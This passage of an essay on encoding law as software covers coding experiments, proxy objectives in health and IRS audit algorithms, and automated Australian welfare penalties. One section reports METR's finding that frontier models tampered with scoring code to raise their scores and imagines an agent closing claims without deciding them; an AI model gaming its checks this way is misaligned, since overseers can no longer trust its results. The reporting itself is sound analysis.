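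All six law students saw the ambiguity, and five of them responded by making the courts' tests more rigid because they thought a computer needed sharp categories. Half of the mixed teams used *Brunner* alone, explaining that it was the more restrictive test. Many of the law students replaced *Brunner*'s "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four. Courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more than that. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges allow debtors a few small comforts, such as a television or a pet.

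A judge applying *Brunner* could find that a family of four with an income of $34,000 and high medical bills would fall below a minimal standard of living if it had to repay its loans. If the parents used a tool based on the poverty line, they would get the answer that they had no case, and they might never ask a judge.

Escher and colleagues show that involving a lawyer can change the type of error without removing it. But the need for a sharp category does not explain why all five of these tools became harsher. A limit of $60,000 is as easy to program as one of $30,000. A generous limit would also have departed from the law, since judges weigh a family's circumstances rather than apply a fixed figure. Its mistakes, however, would have favoured debtors. The law students chose strict limits, apparently because the strictest test was also the most specific one they could find.

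### Confidence and the limits of the study

After the session, the researchers asked the participants whether they would put their tool on a website that gave legal advice to the public. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students said yes. The researchers then asked whether court clerks without legal training could use the tool to decide real cases, with its output recorded as the official outcome. Fifteen computer scientists agreed, but none of the law students did.

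A tool can run exactly as designed and still let fraudsters escape their debts. The computer scientists usually attributed any remaining risk to bugs that further testing would find. To discover a mistake in the design, they would have to check it against the law, and most of them believed they had copied the law directly. Two computer scientists who had discussed the statute with their partners at length joined them in refusing to let the tool decide cases.

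The study does not show how often professional teams make such mistakes. Its participants were students and recent graduates who were new to the subject, and nobody senior reviewed their work. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of legal hackathons and small nonprofit projects, and caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as the makers of TurboTax. Lack of time is a less likely explanation for the errors, since every team finished early. But a longer project might have let the law students see how the tool treated real debtors.

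The sample is also too small to show that lawyers make no difference. Even if teams with a lawyer produced a correct tool 40 percent of the time, a sample of six teams would contain one success or none almost a quarter of the time. The recordings are more informative than the success rates because they show how an accurate understanding of the law failed to reach the program. A professional team whose lawyers give programmers a written specification could lose information in the same way, although it would have more opportunities to notice.

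### How many offences are there in one drive?

The courts had already settled how the list in the Bankruptcy Code works, so a team could in principle have looked up the answer. A speed limit seems easier still, because it is a number, and in many places speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's knowledge and intentions don't matter. Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, John Nelson and Woodrow Hartzog used speed limits in an experiment they presented in 2013. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

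All of them had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit. Yet the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, which could give a driver more than 500 tickets in an hour.

A police officer with a speed gun measures a passing car once and writes one ticket, but a sensor takes readings continuously. Suppose the limit is 50 miles per hour and a sensor records a car's speed every second. During one trip the car spends 40 seconds at 52, 30 seconds at 54 and 20 seconds at 58, and slows to below the limit in between. The programmer has to decide whether to count this as one offence or many.

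| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading above the limit | 90 |
| One for every continuous stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One for every stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One for every stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

A statute that only forbids driving faster than 50 does not settle which of the first two rules is right. The last two have no basis in those words, but they match what drivers are used to, because police commonly tolerate an excess of 5 to 10 miles per hour. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between the letter of the law, which penalises every violation, and its intent, which tolerates minor ones. That description assumes the legislature wanted the tolerance. Some members may have voted for 50 because they expected the police to ignore drivers at 55, while others may have wanted everyone to stay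 below 50. There is also a practical reason for some tolerance, since hills pushed the car above the limit during the recorded drive even with the cruise control set to it.

The programmers' instructions varied. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney review it, and explained it in person to some of the programmers. The range from zero to hundreds of tickets covers all the programmers, so it partly reflects these different instructions. It also shows only the extremes, and typical programs may have differed much less. The programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy with no legal training, and they worked on data from one car.

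A more experienced programmer would still have had to choose between 90 tickets and three, because the legal text did not give the answer. The researchers concluded that somebody with rule-making authority should make such decisions, and warned against leaving them to outside contractors. They also suggested a body to set standards for automated enforcement. A specification from such a body would make the programs' results more consistent, but it would amount to new law on what counts as an offence, so drivers would have good reason to want a say in it.

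The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and all but one said no. According to Robohub, the exception would agree if she could secretly exempt herself. The computer scientists in the bankruptcy study were much happier to see their tools used, perhaps because few of them expected to go bankrupt. Asking designers to imagine being affected by their own programs may be an easy way to find rules that work badly, though it would not show whether a rule is lawful.

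### When the coders are lawyers

Neither experiment tests coders with legal training. In Australia, Alice Witt and colleagues had coders with similar legal training encode provisions of copyright legislation, and published the results in 2021. According to Burdon and colleagues' summary of the study, the coders encoded the same text in significantly different ways even though they worked collaboratively. Different readings can therefore persist even when all the coders have legal training.

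It is hard to say how different two coded versions are. One coder might write the rule on unmarried partners as a single rule containing an "or", and another as two rules. The texts would look different, but every claimant would get the same decision. If someone replaced the "or" with "and", the text would barely change, but many couples would count as single. Comparing results on a large set of test cases would avoid this problem, but it would miss any difference the cases did not cover.

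*ICAIL 2021*, a blog commentary on the conference where the copyright study appeared, reports that the researchers acknowledged this difficulty. They had few participants, no standard way to measure similarity, and no definitive account of what the legislature intended, which they thought only a court could supply. The blogger disagrees that a court is needed and argues that a reading everyone agrees on is authoritative enough.

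This is a reasonable view of a statute that agencies, lawyers and the people affected have all understood in the same way for years. Agreement among a few coders is much weaker evidence. In the bankruptcy study, several teams independently read the same nonexistent loophole for fraudsters into the law. If the researchers had measured only how similar the programs were, those teams would have seemed to confirm one another. People with the same training can miss the same things, and coders who talk to each other may agree because one of them is more persuasive. Disagreement is more useful to a project team than agreement, because it shows where someone has interpreted the text.

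Burdon and colleagues worked on a harder statute, a 2019 Australian Act on the design and sale of financial products, which Parliament passed after a series of industry scandals. Companies must publish a "target market determination", which states what kind of consumer a product is meant for and why. The financial industry wanted code for automated compliance systems, and the researchers thought that lawmakers might have drafted such an Act partly with coding in mind. Three legally trained coders began work in 2021 and found it difficult. The Act combines prescriptive rules with open-ended principles, and the regulator has published a separate guide on how it interprets them.

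When the plain words of a clause did not determine an answer, the group drew on three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A technocratic coder looks for a technological way to achieve the regulation's purpose. A coherentist wants the result to be consistent with the rest of the law. A regulatory-instrumental coder asks which reading would make the policy work. Burdon and colleagues conclude that a complex statute needs a combination of these approaches, and that different coding tasks call for different ones.

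Including the regulator's guide in a program can change what it checks in a target market determination for a risky investment. A program that follows only the statute's plain words might check whether the document describes a group of consumers and gives a reason. A program that also includes the guide could check whether the description is as specific as the regulator expects. A company would probably prefer the second program, to avoid trouble with the regulator. But the guide is the regulator's interpretation, and a court could reject it, so the company might be following requirements that parliament never enacted.

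The study describes one project and does not measure the accuracy of the resulting code. Its authors include all three coders and two founders of the company that took part. Its criticism of earlier work is still well supported. Australian courts have read statutory words in context since a leading case in 1998, so a coder who never looks beyond the clause is not using the courts' method. The team behind one early project, which encoded British welfare law in 1987, said that accuracy was not a critical consideration. That was acceptable for an experiment in programming, but such projects cannot support the claim that coding leaves a statute's meaning intact.

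Burdon and colleagues also mention a two-sentence provision in which researchers found 48 possible readings, all produced by its sentence structure. Some were much more plausible than others. A competent lawyer would dismiss most of them at once, but a programmer who works from grammar alone has no basis for choosing among them.

### Language models in the programmer's place

The participants in the bankruptcy study worked in 2021, when a programmer could not yet hand the whole task to a capable language model. A model might identify the *Brunner* test in seconds, so the error rates in these experiments are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Some causes of the errors could persist. If a lawyer's outline omits people with several types of debt, a model that writes code from the outline has to fill the gap, as the programmers did. A model that works from the statute alone still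 has to decide how many offences to count in a minute of speeding.

The German work on amendments tested only whether language models could merge changes into a text, which is a narrower task than interpreting one. A fuller test would have a model code a provision several times from differently worded instructions, then run every version on cases with known answers. Consistent results would be reassuring only if they were also correct, because repeated runs of one model are even less independent than coders who trained at the same law school. Outside records, like those in the Korean study, are useful for checking correctness because they do not depend on the model's reading.

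A language model may also make it easier to overlook a mistake. The computer scientists in the bankruptcy study had to read the excerpt and code it themselves, and a few of them stopped when something seemed wrong. Someone who receives a finished program with a fluent explanation has fewer chances to notice a problem. On the other hand, an agency could ask a second model to look for people whom the program treats wrongly, a check the law students rarely made. To test whether that helps, the agency would need correct answers from another source.

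### Clear rules and known answers

Programmers can miscode even a clear rule, though there are good grounds for believing such rules are safe to automate. The legal scholar Harry Surden argues that computers can represent an area of law where officials have little room to reach different conclusions, and personal income tax is a common example. His argument concerns whether the law has a predictable answer, and a particular team may still fail to find that answer and put it into the program. Thirteen of fifteen teams got the section on bankruptcy wrong, even though its structure was settled.

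The speed limit raises a different problem, because its clarity depended on how people enforced it. Officers took one measurement per car, so nobody needed to decide how many offences a minute of speeding contained. When a machine began to take a reading every second, someone had to decide, and the wording of the limit did not settle the answer. A team that sorts provisions into clear and vague ones before coding could easily classify the speed limit as clear. It would do better to ask what the machine will count and whether anyone has ever had to count it before.

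Clear rules do have an advantage, because people can check the results. In the bankruptcy excerpt, a user may or may not have a debt for fraud, may or may not owe domestic support, and may have no student loan, a loan that would cause undue hardship, or a loan that would not. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A lawyer could write down the right advice for all twelve in an afternoon without seeing any code, and testing the tools against that list would have exposed the thirteen faulty ones. One computer scientist in the study proposed a similar check, in which a lawyer would review each of the tool's possible outcomes.

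Someone who did not design the tool has to check it, because the participants could not see their own errors. The checker also has to work from the law, since test cases based on the team's outline would miss whatever the outline left out. For a program as large as the French income tax system, lawyers could not list every combination and would have to choose the cases most likely to go wrong, such as people covered by several provisions at once.

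The list of twelve cases would not settle what counts as undue hardship, because the user or an official would have to answer that question before the tool could give advice. That is sensible if the person answering knows how courts decide the question. If a debtor filling in an online form has to answer it, the tool can apply the clear part of the statute perfectly and still give the wrong advice.

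## Can a statutory goal be written as a quantity to optimise?

A lawyer could list the right answers for the bankruptcy excerpt because most of it attaches fixed results to stated facts. If a provision only states a goal, a lawyer can't derive such a list from it, and anyone who wants a learned system to carry it out has to supply an objective function. More than one function can fit the provision's wording.

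### One hundred training places

Suppose a statute requires an employment agency to offer job training where it is "most appropriate". The agency has 100 places for 300 unemployed people, who fall into three groups of 100. It also has reliable estimates of how many people in each group would find work within a year.

| Group | Find work without training | Find work with training | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|
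| Recently laid off | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Out of work for a year | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Out of work for five years | 10 | 25 | 15 |

A system that maximises the share of trainees who find work gives every place to the recently laid off. The agency can then report that 85 of every 100 trainees found work, although 80 of those 85 would have found it anyway. A system that maximises the number of people who find work because of the training chooses people who have been out of work for a year. If the aim is to serve those at greatest risk of staying unemployed, the places go to people who have been out of work for five years.

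The agency could also combine the last two aims by giving extra weight to hardship. If a job for someone in the five-year group counts as w jobs, training that group is worth 15w, against 20 for the one-year group, so the choice changes once w exceeds 20/15, or about 1.33. The five-year group therefore gets no places at a weight of 1.3 and all of them at 1.4.

The statute does not specify a weight. Its preparatory works might show that parliament wanted to reduce unemployment, which would count against maximising success among trainees, but they are very unlikely to help anyone choose between a weight of 1.3 and one of 1.4.

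The agency may choose the least useful objective because it already has the data for it. Its records of former trainees are enough to maximise success among trainees, but to maximise added jobs it has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without training, which no record contains. The best way to estimate this is to allocate some places at random and compare the results, though this takes time and means turning away some people who would have benefited.

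### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs so that they can offer them extra help. One widely used program ranked patients by their predicted health care costs. This was convenient because caring for sick people generally costs more and the costs were already on record.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's risk scores with patients' medical records at an academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the care programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of Black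 patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The program predicted costs reasonably well, but unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Suppose two patients have the same five illnesses. One sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and her care costs $7,000. A program that predicted costs perfectly would still rank the second patient as less in need of help.

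No statute governed which patients the hospital helped. If one had required it to select patients by need, the program would have failed to comply and still scored well on accuracy tests, because those tests compared its predictions with actual costs.

Researchers have since applied this lesson. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer's group later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. It also notes the group's caution that the figures may not apply elsewhere, because the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre.

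### Choosing whom to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can audit only a small fraction of tax returns. Many of its audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. The amount depends on income and family size, and a child generally counts only if they are a close relative of the claimant and have lived with the claimant for more than half the year.

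Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They checked this method against North Carolina voter records, in which many voters had reported their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. According to a figure quoted in the Government Accountability Office's 2024 report *Tax Enforcement*, audits of EITC claimants accounted for 78 percent of the disparity.

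To find out why, the researchers used another set of nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers the IRS had chosen at random. These showed what an audit would find on all kinds of returns, including those the normal process would have passed over. The researchers could therefore simulate different ways of selecting EITC claimants while keeping the number of audits the same.

| How the returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
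|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: largest predicted underpayment from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The main IRS program for selecting EITC returns for audit looked for people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. A simulation with that objective came close to the real audit rates. When the researchers changed the objective to total underpayment, Black claimants became less likely than others to face an audit in the simulation.

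For example, suppose Ann claims $3,000 too much in credits because her nephew lived with her for only five months of the year. Bob hides most of his business income, which lowers his tax by $15,000 and gets him $2,000 in credits he would not otherwise have received. An algorithm that looks for the largest overclaimed credits selects Ann, but one that looks for the largest total underpayment selects Bob, who owes $17,000.

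Elzayn and colleagues found that mistakes about children were more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules fit some family structures badly. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. An algorithm with no information about race could therefore produce a large racial disparity in either direction, depending on its objective.

The objective explains only part of the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed the most in credits, audit rates would still have differed by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 in reality. Poor data may explain some of the rest. For example, birth certificates were more likely to lack the father's details when the child appeared on a Black taxpayer's return, which can make a valid claim look doubtful.

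It is hard to say which objective Congress wanted. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the law makes "fair and equitable treatment" of taxpayers a standard for the agency. The 1998 provision the report cites requires the IRS to evaluate its employees by that standard every year but does not define the standard. IRS officials told the inspector general that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. But Ann is the worse offender if noncompliance means overclaimed credits, and Bob is the worse offender if it means unpaid tax.

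The actual 2014 selection did badly on both definitions, because racial gaps remained among claimants with similar overclaims and among those with similar underpayments. Even a vague standard can therefore rule out some results.

Elzayn and colleagues state that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other kinds of noncompliance. But they trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration agreed to enforce it more strictly. Someone who looks for a majority's intention might treat that deal as evidence of what legislators wanted, but a textualist would give it little weight unless it appeared in a statute.

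### Goals without weights

Even an agency that measures everything correctly has to decide how much each thing matters. An audit can recover unpaid tax, but it also takes staff time and burdens the taxpayer, who may have done nothing wrong. A low-income family may wait months for a refund it needs for rent.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines how such choices affect different income groups. A simplified example with two tax returns shows why these choices matter.

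| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant error | 90% | 30% |
| Unpaid tax if there is an error | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $450 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $1,000 |
| Expected tax per dollar spent | $18 | $6 |

An algorithm that targets the most likely errors selects A, as does one that maximises the return on each dollar spent. One that targets the largest expected amount selects B. A policy document could describe any of these three goals as "effective enforcement".

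Black and colleagues found the same pattern in the random audits from 2010 to 2014. When they changed the target from the probability of an error to its expected size, the simulated audits detected $10 billion in tax instead of $3.6 billion and shifted towards people with high incomes. When they maximised the return on the cost of each audit, the audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes. The IRS usually audits these people by post, whereas audits of the richest tenth could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

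Targeting expected amounts raised more money, but between 20 and 23 percent of those audits found no significant error, a higher share than when the algorithm looked for probable errors. Whether the extra money justified auditing a larger number of honest taxpayers depends on how much weight each consideration deserves, which can't be determined from the data. The researchers did not have the exact models the IRS used, so their results describe the effect of changing the objective, not the agency's actual performance.

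A legislature that can't agree on a weight could set a limit instead. In the training example, it might reserve 30 of the 100 places for people who have been out of work for five years and let the system maximise added jobs with the rest. If each group's average effect holds for the members who get places, the 30 reserved places add 4.5 jobs and the other 70 add 14. The total is 18.5, which is 1.5 fewer than the 20 jobs added without the reservation. Legislators may find it easier to vote for 30 places than for a hardship weight of 1.4, but they are still deciding how many jobs to give up to help the worst off.

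A system will also tend to do the least that a constraint requires. Black and colleagues required their algorithm to audit each income group at least as often as the group below it. This reduced the detected tax by only about $50 million. But the algorithm concentrated on the fourth-poorest tenth and audited every richer group at the same rate, because that was the lowest rate the rule allowed. If lawmakers had wanted audit rates to rise with income, this result would have met their requirement without achieving what they intended.

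Supporters of optimisation can answer that officials use weights too, even if they don't admit it. An official who gives the last training place to a man five years out of work, rather than to a woman in the one-year group who was more likely to benefit, has in effect decided that his hardship matters more. On this view, choosing one weight openly and applying it to everyone would be fairer.

This is persuasive if the official's choices follow a stable pattern that a formula could copy, but they may not. She might favour the man because he has just recovered from a long illness and this course suits him, and choose differently next week for someone with the same record of unemployment. If her reasons are good, a single weight would remove a judgment that the words "most appropriate" allow. If they are only excuses for inconsistency, the formula would be an improvement. A statute that requires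 individual assessment rules out the formula, but many statutes leave the question open.

### When the measure becomes the target

A measure can also follow a goal closely until someone starts to optimise it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that, in monetary policy, statistical relationships that had seemed reliable tended to break down once policymakers used them to control the economy. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less informative once it is a target. The health program had a different problem, because costs understated Black patients' needs even before anyone used them to select patients.

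Suppose the employment agency counts a trainee as a success if he has a job 90 days after the course. In the past, people who had a job at that point usually kept it. Then the agency starts paying training companies for each success, and some companies arrange temporary jobs that end on day 91. The success rate rises while lasting employment stays the same or falls.

This can happen even if nobody cheats, because every prediction contains errors and some people's scores are too high by chance. If a system picks the 100 highest scores out of 10,000, it will pick a disproportionate number of people whose scores were too high, so the group's results will be worse than predicted.

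The IRS's "no-change rate" is open to this problem. It is the share of audits that end without an adjustment to the tax, and a low rate suggests the agency is choosing the right returns. But if someone does not answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim, which counts as an adjustment. Black and colleagues cite a study in which up to 75 percent of EITC audits by mail ended in a finding of noncompliance because the taxpayer did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was insufficient.

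Suppose the agency sends 100 letters. Sixty people do not reply, 25 reply and lose the credit, and 15 reply and keep it. The no-change rate is 15 percent overall, but 37.5 percent among the 40 people who replied. An algorithm that learned to minimise the official rate could lower it by selecting people who don't answer letters, such as those who move often. Some of them would be entitled to the credit. Financial Planning reports that GAO has advised the IRS to calculate several no-change rates, including one that leaves out audits decided by default.

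Recent AI systems can exploit a measure more actively. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported that leading models sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by interfering with the scoring. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the code that timed it. When METR questioned the models, their answers indicated that they could recognise that the user did not want this behaviour.

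This supports the objection that a system can understand the law without following it. The models in these tests could edit files that affected their own scores. A program that only ranks tax returns cannot do this, but an AI agent with access to an agency's case files might be able to. If officials told it to reduce the number of open claims, it could close them without deciding them.

### Seeing a proxy and correcting it

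Defenders of optimisation reply that people pursue proxies too. A training company can seek out jobs that last 91 days without an algorithm, and politicians had pushed the IRS towards EITC claimants before the IRS introduced its main program for selecting them in 2001. The defenders add that people can at least see and correct an explicit proxy, which is also part of the argument that cost functions make a law's goals public.

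The tax research supports this reply in one important respect. Because software selected most of the EITC returns, researchers could change the objective, hold everything else constant and calculate who would face an audit. It would have been impractical to have thousands of officials repeat a year's work with a different priority. Similarly, changing what the health program predicted could correct every patient's score at once.

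But few people could see the problem. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential, and it had no data on race. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023) recounts that the research became possible after President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess their effects on racial equity. Treasury economists then gave the Stanford team access to anonymised returns. Even inside the government, an explicit rule can go unexamined for a long time. FedScoop reported that GAO found some of the risk scores in the EITC program varied by sex, and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

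The IRS has a good reason to keep some of this secret. If it published the signs that lead to an audit, dishonest taxpayers would avoid them. But it could still publish the program's objective. Telling people that the program looks for overclaimed credits and not for hidden business income reveals much less than a list of warning signs would, and the objective is what Congress and the public most need to know.

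Detecting the problem also required the random audits. An agency that audits only the returns its algorithm selects learns a lot about people like Ann and very little about people like Bob, so its records will seem to confirm that it was right to look for people like Ann. Similarly, an employment agency that trains only the recently laid off learns little about how training would affect anyone else.

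Correction has been slower and less certain than the reply suggests. The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. In 2024 it introduced a new scoring model and began developing two machine-learning pilots, one focused on business expenses. It also cut new EITC audits by 53 percent in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. However, TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, so nobody could tell whether the changes had worked. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

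Fewer audits will reduce the burden on EITC claimants as a group, but Black claimants could still face a higher rate than others. Fewer audits may also cost the public money. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. The timing does not show that the reduction in audits caused the increase. If it contributed, someone would have to decide how many improper payments to accept in return for fewer audits of poor families, and the standard of "fair and equitable treatment" does not give the answer.

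The agency had also lost just over a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents by mid-2025, and AI could lead to more audits by post (Sahadi, 2026, *What are your chances of being audited*). One IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits (FedScoop, *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*). Yet the IRS is using AI more widely. By September 2026 it had hundreds of uses for AI, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

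The objective that finds the most unpaid tax also requires the most work from staff. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that an audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the agency had switched its objective from overclaimed credits to total underpayment, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would have risen from 3 to 93 percent. The researchers expected the extra tax detected to far exceed the extra cost. But the IRS pays its examiners from the budget Congress gives it, so it might be unable to afford the audits even if it knew the new objective was better.

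## How deployed systems have departed from their statutes

Three Australian systems and one Polish system can be compared with the law more closely than the IRS's choice of audits can. A court, a public inquiry or an ombudsman (an official who investigates government agencies) has examined each one, and documents or testimony show at least part of how the important choices were made. People wrote the rules for all four, so none of the departures comes from a machine that learned something unexpected.

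### A change from "must" to "may"

Australians who receive unemployment payments have to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has tracked whether they do. Employment agencies under contract to the government record a demerit when someone misses an obligation without a valid reason. After five demerits, a person whom officials judge capable of meeting the requirements enters a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment and must wait four weeks before applying again.

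Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said officials must reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may". In the bill's explanatory memorandum, the government wrote that officials could now decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". A person might, for example, miss a morning appointment but attend later the same day.

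For a third failure in the penalty zone, the amendment changes only the end of the rule:

Before: IF persistent failure AND no reasonable excuse, THEN cancel.

After: IF persistent failure AND no reasonable excuse, THEN decide whether to cancel.

Suppose a man confuses the time of a 9 a.m. appointment and arrives at 2 p.m., and an official finds that this is no excuse. That finding settled the case under the old rule, but under the new one the official must still consider whether losing four weeks' money is a suitable response to arriving five hours late.

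Officials never took this extra step, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If they found none, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The computer cancelled payments this way from 2018 until 4 July 2024.

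According to a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. Some outlets printed a figure ten times as high, such as the 9,642 in IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, because the first report has a footnote mark, 2, directly after "964", and the mark ran into the figure.

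### Why nobody changed the system

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, prepared the amendment, believing that the new wording only brought the Act closer to existing practice. DEWR's policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment implied. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the new wording was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

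Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, a month before the government introduced the bill, Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

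The explanatory memorandum also reflected DEWR's belief that processes would stay the same. Anyone who, like Tan, thinks a majority can adopt the minister's explanation of a bill could therefore argue that parliament meant automatic cancellation to continue. But the same memorandum said officials would have the flexibility not to cancel, which they cannot use if the computer cancels before they have considered whether to. The question is easier for a textualist, because the word "may" gives officials a choice whatever DEWR expected. The Ombudsman concluded that the agencies had acted contrary to law, and DEWR accepted all of his recommendations.

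Isomorphism, the method of tying each piece of code to one provision, would have shown a maintainer exactly which rule to edit, but DEWR saw nothing to change. Supporters of Rules as Code could answer that anyone drafting the code alongside the bill would have had to write down what follows "may". This might well have exposed the misunderstanding. But the coder would have taken instructions from the same policy team, which would probably have described its existing process.

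Testing did not reveal the error either. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its business rules, the working instructions on which the program is based, but it had not revised those rules to reflect the new discretion. A team at Services Australia checked whether legislation and policy supported decisions, but the agency assumed that they supported automatic cancellation.

The same system also had ordinary programming faults. DEWR's IT staff discovered the first in April 2020. That error and a second one kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth had existed since the launch in 2018, but DEWR did not identify it until May 2024. These are execution gaps, in which the software departs from its specification, and technical staff were able to find them. Someone had to compare the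 specification with the Act to notice the missing discretion.

### Finding and repairing the error

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations four months later, without a public announcement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought the draft advice gave it enough reason to act, and that by waiting it had shifted the risk to job seekers.

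Even after the pause, 45 people lost their payments automatically under a related provision, section 42AM. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation.

DEWR then reviewed the past decisions and chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the discretion lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that by 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964. By DEWR's test, the missing step had therefore changed the result for about two thirds of the people affected. This is a rare measure of how much a discretion can matter, but a rough one, because reviewers had to judge what an official would have decided, in some cases more than three years earlier. The true share could be higher, since reviewers did not recommend compensation where they had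 too little information to show a loss.

At that point 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. For instance, someone who had borrowed money to cover the missing payment had to make an additional claim and find old records to support it, even though the agencies had caused the loss. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service.

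Restoring the discretion will not be enough if officials lack the facts to use it. The Ombudsman observed interviews in which Services Australia's staff had only minimal, generic information from the employment agencies. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of findings that a person could not meet the requirements were due to newly disclosed information. The result could depend on how willing a person was to describe an illness or a family crisis to a stranger. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) says the government has also announced A$44 million to fix the framework's known problems, to be spent mostly on human decision-makers.

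The amending Act also required the head of DEWR to create a framework of digital protections, covering matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy. More than three years later, no framework was in place because DEWR had deferred its draft to keep it consistent with wider government work on automated decisions. This further failure to carry out the Act was not caused by a computer.

### Debts with no legal basis

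The wider work on automated decisions followed an inquiry into Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme Australia ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, usually a year. The scheme spread each total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as actual income unless the person supplied other evidence.

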